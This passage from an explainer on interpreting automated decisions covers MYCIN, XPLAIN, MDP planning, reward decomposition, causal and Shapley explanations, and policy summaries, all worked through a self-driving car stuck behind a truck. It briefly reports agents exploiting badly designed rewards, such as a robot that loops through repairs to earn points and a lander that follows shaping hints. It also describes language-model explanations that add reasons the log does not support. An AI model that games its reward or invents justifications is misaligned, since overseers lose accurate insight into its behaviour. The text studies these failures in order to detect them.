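| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

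The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank the top scorers reliably. The result shows that a program made of readable rules could perform as well as specialists on a hard task. The raters never saw MYCIN's explanations, so the result is not evidence about them.

MYCIN never went into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another account by its builders, attributes this mostly to mundane obstacles. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A session could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. Work on the program stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made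 its knowledge out of date.

In a later survey by the same group, physicians ranked the ability to explain reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice-giving program. MYCIN could explain its reasoning but never reached a clinic. The group's next system, ONCOCIN, was used in a clinic to help manage chemotherapy. It took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form that doctors otherwise filled in by hand.

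### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that its explanations helped them little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) traces the difficulty to rules such as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

MYCIN could repeat its rule against giving tetracycline to young children but could not give the reason for it. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, so doctors avoid it in young children. MYCIN contained none of these steps. It did not need them, because they are the same for every child and the rule can go directly from age to prescription. Experts skip such steps too. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

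The missing reason matters when the rule is wrong for the case. If a child has a potentially fatal infection and tetracycline is the drug that would treat it, a doctor who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth can decide to break it. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

Some conditions in a rule aren't reasons for its conclusion. One MYCIN rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition stopped the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a printed trace lists both conditions as if they were evidence. The order of conditions could also encode a plan for the diagnosis that the rule's author never wrote down.

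Adding reasons raises the problem of where to stop. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon involves chemical bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation can stop when it reaches an idea the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable. But a satisfying reason can be false. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose", an explanation that biologists have since discredited.

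A decade later, Clancey (1993) described such reasons in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* as design rationales, which are written after the fact and help later readers interpret and improve a rule. He no longer regarded them as objective documentation of why a rule is correct.

The car's 150-metre rule needs a rationale of this kind. Suppose passing takes seven seconds, during which the car moves forward 35 metres and an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 97 metres. The car then needs 132 metres of clear road, and the other 18 are a margin. The rule doesn't state the oncoming speed it assumes, so a reader needs this rationale to see that it is unsafe on a road where traffic does 80 km/h and the car would need about 191 metres.

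### Deriving the rules from their reasons

William Swartout's solution was to have a program write the rules and record how it derived them. He used this approach in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) to rebuild major parts of the digitalis advisor that could not explain its dose reductions. XPLAIN started from two kinds of knowledge, which people supplied separately.

The domain model held facts about cause and effect, such as that high calcium and low potassium each add to the effect of digitalis on the heart's rhythm. The old advisor had lacked the fact about calcium. The domain principles held general methods. One was that if a finding and a drug both contribute to the same dangerous effect, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present.

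An automatic programmer broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals until it reached steps a computer could execute. To anticipate toxicity, it searched the domain model for findings that matched the relevant principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a separate check for each. It also stored the tree of goals, principles and facts that led to each step.

The effect shows when a doctor asks why the program needs the patient's calcium level. The old advisor listed its goals: it was beginning therapy, therefore checking sensitivities, therefore checking sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN answered that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity, and that high calcium affects the heart in the same way as low potassium, which it had already described, so it would also reduce the dose for high calcium. The old advisor's traces also included internal bookkeeping, such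 as adding a condition to a list, which meant nothing to a doctor.

These justifications are faithful because the program derived its steps from the facts it cites. They are only as reliable as those facts, and they can be incomplete. XPLAIN prompted the developer for any number a step needed, so it could explain why the dose should fall but not why it should fall by a quarter. The approach also takes more work, since someone has to write down the causes and the general methods before there is a program to run.

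For the car, the domain model would contain the speed of traffic and the time a pass takes, and a principle would require a clear view longer than the distance both vehicles cover in that time. The software could then calculate that a pass needs a clear view of 132 metres on one road and 191 on another, and cite the speeds when asked. The engineers would still have to justify the margin beyond the distance covered.

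### Putting a trace into words

The same decision to wait for the person beside the truck can be worded in at least three ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | The car is waiting because a person is within 2 metres of the truck. |
| Argument structure | *Decision:* wait. *Fact:* a person is 1 metre from the truck. *Rule:* 4. *Reason for the rule:* people who are unloading may step into the road. *Argument that lost:* the truck is parked and the view is clear, so pass (rule 3). |
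| Language model | We're holding back because someone is unloading the truck and could step out in front of us. |

Templates can't introduce a reason, because only the values filled in from the log vary. They can be clumsy, and they repeat whatever is in the rules, including conditions that aren't really reasons, such as MYCIN's age limit. Wallis and Shortliffe add that MYCIN didn't consider who was asking or what that person wanted to know.

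An argument structure has a labelled place for each part of an argument, including the reason for the rule and the case for the alternative. This makes missing parts easy to notice, which is useful to auditors and courts. However, few passengers would want to read the finished argument, and someone still has to write the reasons.

The language model's sentence is the most natural of the three, but the trace does not support two of its statements. The log has a person near the truck but nothing about unloading. The danger of someone stepping out is probably why an engineer wrote rule 4, but unless the model received that reason from a record, the justification is plausible but invented. The sentence also omits that the car would otherwise have passed.

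A developer can test a language model's explanations by splitting each sentence into separate statements and checking every statement against the log. Statements with no match in the log are additions, and decisive log entries that appear in no statement are omissions. The test should use the system's own logs, including ones with negations, exceptions and near misses, because a language model that handles simple logs well may still turn "not known to be parked" into "not parked". A more cautious design lets the model choose the order and tone while ordinary code inserts the facts, thresholds and negations.

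### "Because" or "if only"

A trace can support a causal explanation, which gives the conditions that led to the action, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different action. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared the two for automated rooms where rules control lamps, blinds and speakers.

The software looks for rules that would produce the outcome the user expected and rules that prevent it. It then searches for the smallest change that would allow that outcome. It gives priority to changes the user can make, because a suggestion to leave the room is more useful than one to make the sun shine.

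The paper's own example shows how easily interacting rules can make a counterfactual explanation wrong. Two rules with priorities 4 and 2 are keeping a lamp on, and a third rule with priority 3 would turn it off if the room were empty. The paper's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. But whether the highest or the lowest number wins, one of the two "on" rules outranks the "off" rule, so the lamp stays on. Software should rerun the rules with the proposed change before it shows a counterfactual.

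In the user study, 17 people looked at slides of six puzzling situations, such as a meeting room door that stayed locked, and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Participants favored neither type of explanation overall. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94 for the counterfactuals) and the content about the same (3.53 against 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the outcome.

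This evidence is weak because the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, no participant faced a real problem in a real room, and the study measured what people liked rather than whether they understood the system better. The low language score may also reflect the stiff template behind the counterfactuals, and the paper suggests that language models could improve the wording.

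One scene resembles the case of the truck with no hazard lights. A speaker stayed off, and the causal explanation was that no rule had been executed. That explanation is accurate but nearly useless, because when a system does nothing, the person asking usually needs to know what would have made it act. The stuck car should therefore tell its passenger that it would pass if it could establish that the truck was parked.

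### How rule bases go wrong

Rules that are sensible individually can lead to bad conclusions when combined. MYCIN's builders gave it overlapping rules so that one missing test result would not ruin a diagnosis. When all the results were available, nothing stopped the program from counting related evidence twice. The builders had to look for overlaps by hand, put related evidence into single rules and adjust the certainty factors. If an expert accepts every rule in a trace but finds the conclusion too confident, the program may be counting related evidence more than once.

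Cut-offs cause a different problem, because a small change in one rule's certainty can change the result. MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less. Its builders call this threshold arbitrary and introduced it to spare the doctor pointless questions. Two rules that each gave *Streptococcus* a certainty of 0.1 combined to 0.19, so the program dropped the organism. If one of them had given 0.12, the total would have been 0.208 and the program would have kept it.

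The car has the same problem whenever it turns an uncertain measurement into yes or no. If its camera software is 55% sure that the hazard lights are on and the cut-off is 50%, the trace records only that they are on. Decisions that flip back and forth while the scene barely changes are a sign of this problem.

Exceptions accumulate, as the fifth truck rule shows. A rule base is becoming hard to maintain when most new rules exist to cancel older ones, or when fixing one incident makes another recur. The meaning of a word in the rules can also broaden. Clancey found that "significance" in MYCIN had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. In the car's rules, "parked" could come to include broken-down, unloading and abandoned trucks, and an investigator who read the word in a trace could no longer tell which of these the car had detected.

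All this makes upkeep difficult. XCON, a forward-chaining program, configured the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold. The teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986 at 95–98% accuracy and saving the company about $25 million a year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that the company developed a new rule language for its successor.

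Changing half of 6,200 rules each year means making about twelve edits every working day, and each edit can leave the recorded reason for a rule out of date.

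## Explaining decisions planned with a Markov decision process

Engineers who plan with a Markov decision process (MDP) avoid most of this editing because they can change a cost or a probability and the planning algorithm recalculates the whole policy. But they lose the trace that made MYCIN's conclusions easy to follow. A planner's trace is a long series of additions and multiplications, and checking it would confirm only that the arithmetic was correct. Khan, Poupart and Black (2011), in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, conclude that experts need to check the transition probabilities and rewards instead. An explanation should therefore point to the probabilities and rewards that led to the action.

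An MDP makes these inputs explicit, but the Q-values used to choose between actions are harder to interpret. Each Q-value is an average over every future the model allows, so comparing two of them shows how much better one action is than the other, but not why.

### The truck as a planning problem

Suppose that each step of delay carries a penalty of 1, and that the truck has a 0.1 chance of leaving in each step. Passing takes one step and has a 0.002 chance of causing a collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Later penalties are not discounted, and they stop once the car is past the truck or the truck has gone. These numbers are illustrative.

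Passing now costs one step of delay plus the expected cost of a collision:

$$-1 - 0.002 \times 1000 = -3$$

If the car waits one step and then passes, it pays 1 for the wait. There is a 0.9 chance that the truck is still there and the car has to pass after all:

$$-1 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -3.7$$

Waiting until the truck leaves takes ten steps on average and carries no risk of collision.

| Plan | Delay | Collision risk | Total |
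|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Wait one step, then pass | −1.9 | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Wait until the truck leaves | −10 | 0 | −10 |

So the car passes, and its log would show a Q-value of −3 for passing and −3.7 for waiting. The −3.7 is easy to misread because a Q-value assumes that the car acts optimally after the first action, and here the best action after waiting one step is to pass. The log therefore compares passing now with passing one step later, and it doesn't include the −10 that a passenger might have in mind.

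One more step of waiting costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of making the pass unnecessary. It is worthwhile only if passing costs more than 10, which happens when the chance of a collision exceeds 0.009. Above that figure the car waits until the truck leaves, because the same calculation applies at every later step. The other inputs have thresholds too:

| Input | Value in the model | The car waits if the value is |
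|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 0.002 | above 0.009 |
| Cost of a collision | 1,000 | above 4,500 |
| Chance that the truck leaves in one step | 0.1 | above 0.33 |
| Cost of one step of delay | 1 | below 0.22 |

These thresholds are often more useful to an engineer than the Q-values. The decision to pass is wrong if the true chance of a collision is more than four and a half times the estimate, and estimates of rare events can easily be wrong by that much.

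### Two foils, two explanations

A passenger who asks "Why pass rather than wait a moment?" is comparing the first two plans. Waiting a moment would add 0.9 to the expected delay and remove only 0.2 of the risk, so a fair answer is that the truck would probably still have been there. If the passenger asks "Why not wait until it goes?", waiting would add 9 to the delay and remove the whole risk of 2, so a fair answer must disclose that the car accepted a small risk of collision to avoid a long delay.

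A cause that both outcomes share, such as the oxygen in the barn fire that Rachum and colleagues describe, cannot explain the difference between them. Subtracting one plan's scores from another's removes whatever the plans share. Nine-tenths of the collision risk is common to passing now and passing after one step, so it drops out of the first comparison, but none of it drops out of the second.

The software can't answer questions about foils that the model leaves out. For example, the model contains no action for turning round, so it has no Q-value for answering "Why not turn round?" The software should report this instead of answering a different question. It also has to identify which foil the passenger means, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) suggests letting users state it themselves.

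Explanations that compare a decision with its alternatives give people more to read. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a study in which people supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system and saw this kind of explanation for its proposed manoeuvre. They generally found the explanations helpful, but their answers also suggested a heavier workload. One participant expected the explanations to shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

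### The shortest explanation that suffices

When a model has only two kinds of cost, an engineer can do the subtraction by hand, but explaining decisions from a larger model requires a method for choosing what to mention. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) tested such a method on two models in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. One was for recommending pairs of courses to computer science students and had 117.4 million states. The other was for deciding when to prompt a person with dementia who was washing their hands.

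The method starts with occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency $\lambda(s')$ is the expected number of times the system will be in state $s'$ if it starts in $s_0$ and follows its policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted:

$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda(s)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each state's frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy. This is the same number that the usual calculation produces, but it is now a sum over situations that people can name. The rest of the method picks out the parts of the sum that matter:

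1. Group together all states that give the same reward, such as all those in which the student has completed the degree requirements. Each group contributes one term to the sum, $\lambda r$, its total frequency times its reward. If the reward has several components, each value of each component has its own term.
2. Calculate what each term adds to the argument. If the explanation leaves a term out, the method assumes the worst and replaces $r$ with the lowest reward that component can have, $r_{\min}$. The gain from including the term is therefore $\lambda(r - r_{\min})$.
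3. Sort the terms by gain, largest first.
4. Add terms in that order until the action beats every alternative even under the worst-case assumption:

$$\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i r_{\min,i} > Q(s_0, a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

5. Put each selected term into a template. The first template is for actions that lead to a situation far more often, or far less often, than any alternative (by default, a factor of two). The second is for actions that have the highest or lowest frequency by a smaller margin. The third just gives the frequency.

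The selected terms prove that the action is the best in the model. A worse action can never pass the test in step 4, so the method cannot produce a one-sided justification for it. Without that test, citing a good consequence could justify almost any action.

For the truck, count twenty steps in all, with two reward components, delay and collision:

| Term | Expected steps | Contribution | Contribution if left out | Gain |
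|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 19.998 | 0 | −19,998 | 19,998 |
| Not delayed | 19 | 0 | −19 | 19 |
| Delayed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Collision | 0.002 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

With only the first term included, the lower bound on the value of passing is −22, which is below the value of waiting, −3.7. Adding the second term raises the bound to −3, which is above −3.7, so the method stops. In the wording of the templates, passing is likely to take the car to "no collision" about 19.998 times, which is as low as any other action, and to "not delayed" about 19 times, which is as high as any other action.

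This explanation is correct and sufficient, but few passengers would find it useful. It has no separate line for the chance of a collision, which is the main argument against passing. It could never have one, because including a term that already has the worst possible reward adds nothing.

The explanations are short. In 382 randomly generated handwashing situations, Khan and colleagues needed between two and six of the 19 terms. Course recommendations needed one or two of four terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

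They also showed 37 students three computed explanations each, which gave 111 responses. In 65 of these (59%), the student could understand the explanation without further information. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine. Most of the other disagreements concerned things the model left out, such as a student's interests, so no explanation of the model could have resolved them. The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group and the study did not establish whether the students were right to change their minds.

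Many students wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for both choices, which makes the explanation contrastive.

### Splitting the reward by type

A more direct way to compare two actions is to keep the kinds of reward separate throughout the calculation. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, do this for agents that learn Q-values, and a planner can do the same with an explicit model. Each action gets one Q-value per reward type, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. The difference between two actions is then a list of reasons:

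$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

For passing compared with waiting one step, $\Delta$ is +0.9 for delay and −0.2 for collision risk, which is the comparison the passenger needed.

When there are many reward types, the method shortens the list to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. It then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages was necessary. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that Khan's method is stricter and produces longer explanations, because it uses worst-case values for anything it omits. Their own method uses the values the agent predicted and shows the user some of the disadvantages.

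The short list can omit something important. Suppose the car's model also had a cost for uncomfortable steering, which counted 0.3 against passing. The saving in delay, 0.9, would still outweigh both disadvantages, so it would be the only advantage listed. The method then needs only one disadvantage to complete the explanation and chooses the largest, so the passenger would hear about the uncomfortable steering but not the risk of a collision. A designer who uses this method in a car should probably make it always list safety costs, however small.

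The separate Q-values must also describe the same future behaviour. An earlier learning method, HRA, trained the Q-value for each type as if the agent would later do whatever was best for that type alone. For delay alone, it is best to pass after one step of waiting, so waiting scores −1.9. For collision risk alone, it is best never to pass, so waiting scores 0. The total for waiting is −1.9, which is higher than the −3 for passing, so the car waits. It does the same at every later step, for a true expected value of −10. Its explanation would list 1.9 steps of delay and no risk, a combination that no plan can achieve.

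Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected this by updating each type's value on the assumption that the agent will take the action that is best overall. They proved that these values then converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table, but they had no such proof for neural networks.

They also used the method to inspect an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the ground, rewards for low speed and for closeness to the landing pad accounted for nearly all of its choices, when avoiding a crash should have mattered most. These were shaping rewards, which designers add as hints to speed up learning. The agent landed safely, but ordinary Q-values would not have revealed that it was following the hints and taking almost no account of the goal.

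### Searching for causes

The probabilities in an MDP or the situation itself may explain a decision, as well as the rewards. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can search all three for causes. It treats the planner's calculation as a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. The analyst decides which variables could count as causes and holds the rest fixed.

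There are two ways to ask what would have changed the action. The first keeps the policy and changes the situation, for example by adding an oncoming car. The second keeps the situation, changes a reward or a probability, and recalculates the policy. Together they produce four kinds of explanation, and for the truck these might be:

| Cause | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Current situation | The car is passing because the truck is stationary and the oncoming lane looks clear. |
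| Rewards | The car is passing because delay has a cost. |
| Probabilities | The car is passing because the truck is unlikely to leave soon. |
| Future situations | The car is passing because it will then have a clear road ahead. |

An input is a cause of an action if changing it changes the action, either alone or together with changes to other inputs that would not have changed the action without it. Each cause has a responsibility score, which is higher when more of the input's alternative values change the action and lower when other inputs must also change.

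Suppose an engineer tests five values for the chance of a collision: 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Two of the five would make the car wait, so the score is 0.4. If the values for the truck's chance of leaving are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, only the last would make the car wait, so the score is 0.2. The chance of a collision is therefore the better factor to mention in the explanation.

Now let the cost of a collision be 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000. None of these values changes the action by itself, since passing would cost at most 9. But if the chance of a collision were 0.005, a collision cost of 2,000 would be enough to make the car wait. The collision cost is still a cause, but it changes the action only when combined with one other change, so the method halves what this case adds to the score.

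The scores depend on which values the engineer allows and how a cause is defined. If the list had included a collision cost of 5,000, that cost would have been a cause on its own. Nashed and colleagues compared two definitions with Shapley values, a common way of dividing credit among inputs, and found that the lists of top causes differed by roughly 10–20% on average.

An exact search tries every combination of alternative values and quickly becomes too slow as the number of inputs grows. The sampled version tries random combinations instead. Everything it returns meets the definition of a cause, but it can miss causes. The chance of missing a cause with score $\rho$ after $n$ independent samples is at most $(1-\rho)^n$. For a score of 0.05 and 100 samples, that bound is 0.6%. Sampling is therefore reasonable when a passenger is waiting for an answer, and an investigator with months available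 can run it for longer.

The method can show why the car chose an action, but not why the action turned out as it did. If the car passes and collides, an accident investigator also needs to know why the one-in-500 event happened on this occasion, and has to get that from the sensor record.

### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues tested their explanations on 189 people in the United States and Canada. Each person watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four explanations came from the causal method and three from older methods, and all seven took the form "the car did X because of Y".

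| Place | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | Causal method: current situation |
| 1–2 (tied) | Causal method: future situations |
| 3 | Older method based on the current situation |
| 4–5 (tied) | Causal method: rewards |
| 4–5 (tied) | Causal method: probabilities |
| 6 | Khan and colleagues' method, based on rewards |
| 7 | Older method based on probabilities |

People preferred explanations that referred to the situation. Even when these came from an older method, they did better than the causal method's explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. For each of the three types of explanation, the causal method also did better than the older method. For example, one older explanation was that the car had moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that the car was two seconds from a collision there and that the right lane was empty.

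This is good evidence about what to tell passengers first, but it doesn't show that they understood the car any better, because nobody had to predict what it would do next or spot a mistake. Engineers may need the opposite of what passengers need, since the rewards and probabilities are what engineers can correct.

A second study, with 199 people, gives a reason to be careful with preferences. Some participants imagined being drivers who could take control of the car. Explanations based on the current situation led to the fewest requests to take over, and explanations based on rewards seemed to lead to the most, although the car drove the same way in every case. The study did not examine whether taking over would have been wise, so explanations that lead to fewer requests may be reassuring drivers when they ought to act.

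Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested understanding directly. Their 124 participants, none with any training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game, predicted its moves and then described how it made decisions. Some saw bars that split each Q-value by reward type, some saw maps that highlighted the parts of the game that the Q-values were most sensitive to, some saw both, and some saw neither.

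People who saw the reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who didn't, but only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none. At three of the 14 decision points, however, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

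The agent's Q-values also wrongly predicted penalties for mistakes it no longer made. It had learned those values while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit its own side. Only eight participants noticed this fault. All eight had seen the reward bars, but most participants who saw the bars missed it.

The explanation people prefer may not be the one that best helps them understand an agent, so it makes sense to measure preference and understanding separately. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) does this in comparing reward bars with displays of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one study, each participant saw a single type of explanation and answered questions about the agent's priorities. In the other, participants saw several types and said which they preferred.

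### Faithful explanations of a wrong model

All these methods take the model as given. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot justify the rewards or the probabilities, because it contains no information beyond them. Swartout's XPLAIN could at least cite the medical facts behind a rule.

The truck model's collision penalty of 1,000 is questionable. If a step lasts five seconds, that penalty makes a collision only as bad as 83 minutes of delay. Few people would accept that, and with any penalty above 4,500 the car would have waited. An advantage of MDPs is that an auditor can find such a number, dispute it and recalculate the policy. But the model doesn't include a reason for choosing 1,000, so whoever approved the number has to give one.

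Causal analysis can expose a less obvious bad reward. Nashed and colleagues describe a robot that earned 2 points for each repair and lost 1 for most moves, so its best policy was to go to the service point and be repaired repeatedly. The rewards for two of its destinations both influenced which way it turned if repairs lost it a point instead, but one of them had no effect if repairs earned points, because the robot would never get that far. An engineer who saw that a destination's reward had no effect would have good reason to look for the fault.

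Explanations also need states that people can name. Khan and colleagues assume that every variable has a meaningful name, such as "courses completed", but many planners use states that an algorithm made by grouping similar data. The AI Clinician, a model for treating sepsis, is one example. An explanation such as "this action leads to state 418 less often" may be faithful, but a doctor can't use it until someone works out what the cases in state 418 have in common.

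Decisions are harder to explain when some information is hidden. The original handwashing model was a partially observable MDP, which Khan and colleagues simplified by assuming that the system could observe everything. Two years later they still listed partial observability as future work, because it isn't obvious how to explain an action by counting visits to states that nobody can observe.

The truck example shows how the simplification can make predictions less accurate. Suppose the truck is equally likely to be parked for the afternoon or standing in a queue, where it would have a 0.2 chance of leaving in each step. Its overall chance of leaving in the first step is 0.1, as before. If it stays, it is now less likely to be in the queue, so its chance of leaving in the second step falls to about 0.089.

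Now suppose the chance of a collision is 0.01, so that passing carries a penalty of 11. Waiting one more step is worthwhile only while the truck's chance of leaving is above 1/11, or about 0.091. A car that keeps track of both possibilities therefore waits for one step and then passes. Nothing on the road has changed in the meantime, so the explanation has to refer to the car's belief that the truck is more likely to be parked the longer it stands still.

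A car with the plain MDP keeps assuming a 0.1 chance that the truck will leave at each step, so it waits until the truck leaves. If the driver has gone to lunch, the car is as stuck as the rule-based one was behind the truck with no hazard lights. A passenger who asks after ten minutes will hear the car's actual reason for waiting, which is that the truck could leave at any moment and passing isn't worth the risk. But if the truck really had a 0.1 chance of leaving every five seconds, the chance of its still being there after ten minutes would be about three in a million. The car's log therefore contains strong evidence against the model, but engineers will find it only if they regularly compare the model's probabilities with what trucks actually did.

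## Explaining a learned model after it has decided

Engineers can compare a planner's probabilities with what trucks do because someone wrote those probabilities down. A network trained on recordings of thousands of trucks may learn something equivalent, but it would be spread across parameters that aren't labeled with what they represent.

Software can record every step of a network's computation, as each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The trace of a decision to pass is therefore complete, but it is millions of unlabelled numbers. People could read MYCIN's trace only because its builders had named everything the rules referred to.

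Post-hoc methods try to supply the missing terms afterwards. Each one answers its own question, and it is easy to take the answer to one question for the answer to another. (Engineers can also train a readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network.)

### Dividing a score among the inputs

One common form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are facts about the scene, and the winnings are the network's score for an action. The share of fact $i$ is

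$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\,\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ facts and $v(T)$ is the score when the network has only the facts in $T$. The bracket is the amount that fact $i$ adds to the facts already present. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly those facts come before $i$. A fact's share is therefore the average amount it adds, over every order in which the facts could arrive.

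Suppose a network scores passing a truck at 0.2 when its input includes neither "truck still for 60 seconds" nor "oncoming lane clear". The score rises to 0.5 with only the first fact, 0.4 with only the second, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | Added by "truck still" | Added by "lane clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Lane first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
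| Average (the share) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A passenger might be told that the car passed mainly because the truck had been still for a minute, and also because the oncoming lane was clear.

The shares of 0.4 and 0.3 don't show whether the car needed both facts to pass, because they are the same whatever score it requires. If the car passes whenever the score is above 0.6, it needed both. If the limit is 0.45, the truck's stillness was enough by itself, and the car would have pulled out without knowing whether anything was coming. An engineer who saw the four original scores and the limit would recognize this danger and take the car with the lower limit off the road.

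The shares also depend on how the software handles a missing fact. The network needs a value for every input, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other scenes and averages the scores. Motorway scenes would give a different starting score from village street scenes, and so different shares. Some of the filled-in scenes may be impossible. With camera images the inputs are pixels, and highlighting the truck doesn't show whether its stillness, size or colour mattered.

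*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) objects that attribution methods "generally remain correlational". This is a little unfair to Shapley values, because the software does change the inputs and rerun the network. The objection applies more clearly to explanations that read named concepts off a network's internal activity. A driving network might show activity for "passenger pickup" during a manoeuvre that the concept did not help cause, and an explanation citing that concept would be plausible but wrong.

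One way to explain a learned model is to add a new output stage to the existing network that passes everything through named concepts before producing an action. Training then penalises the new stage if, for example, a concept that is absent from the scene can alter the action. Researchers have tested this on simulated aircraft, with concepts such as "climb" and "dive", on a driving game and on photographs of birds. However, the measured effects are those of the new stage, so if the original network still drives the car, the concepts explain an imitation of that network.

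Even from a perfect attribution, the passenger could not learn the car's purpose. A network trained to save time and one trained to copy human drivers could produce the same four scores, and therefore the same shares. Neither share refers to the delay the car avoided or the collision it risked. A network with a separate Q-value for each type of reward, like the one Juozapaitis and colleagues inspected for a spacecraft lander, keeps some of this information, but engineers have to design it that way before training.

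### Showing selected moments

A policy summary helps an auditor understand how the car behaves in general without watching thousands of hours of driving. It consists of selected critical states or short sequences of states and actions. Saulières notes that people can also use summaries to compare two policies.

The selection rule matters most. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm from 2018, picks states in which the best action is much better than the worst:

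$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a network has learned the same Q-values for the truck scene as the planner calculated, −3 for passing and −3.7 for waiting. The scene then has an importance of 0.7. If a child runs into the road, braking might score −1 and continuing −1,000, which gives an importance of 999. A summary of ten clips would consist of emergency stops, and the auditor would not see the car pass a truck.

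The Q-values come from the network, so the summary will miss dangers that the network doesn't recognize. If the training data contained no oncoming cars hidden by trucks, the network may give passing and waiting similar values when the choice is most dangerous, and the algorithm will skip that moment. The summary would probably also miss a habit of hesitating behind trucks but never behind vans, because each hesitation reduces the expected reward only slightly. Auditors should therefore ask for some randomly chosen clips and some scenes of their own choosing, though these will still show only what the car does, not why.

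### Searching for a state with a different action

A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the real one in which the policy would have acted differently. Of the post-hoc methods, showing such a state comes closest to the kind of answer that the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be enough in CK's credit case. Anyone with the saved network can easily check that the policy would have acted differently by running the network on the new state.

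*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding such states in a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where a learned policy moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. Each state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. Every method found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested, which were chosen by a rule modelled on HIGHLIGHTS.

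| Method | Where it looks | Time per explanation | Features changed | Results that are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | A second network generates an altered state | Under a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | States the system can reach from the present one | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | Different actions from now on | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
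| RACCER-Rewind | Different actions in the recent past | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

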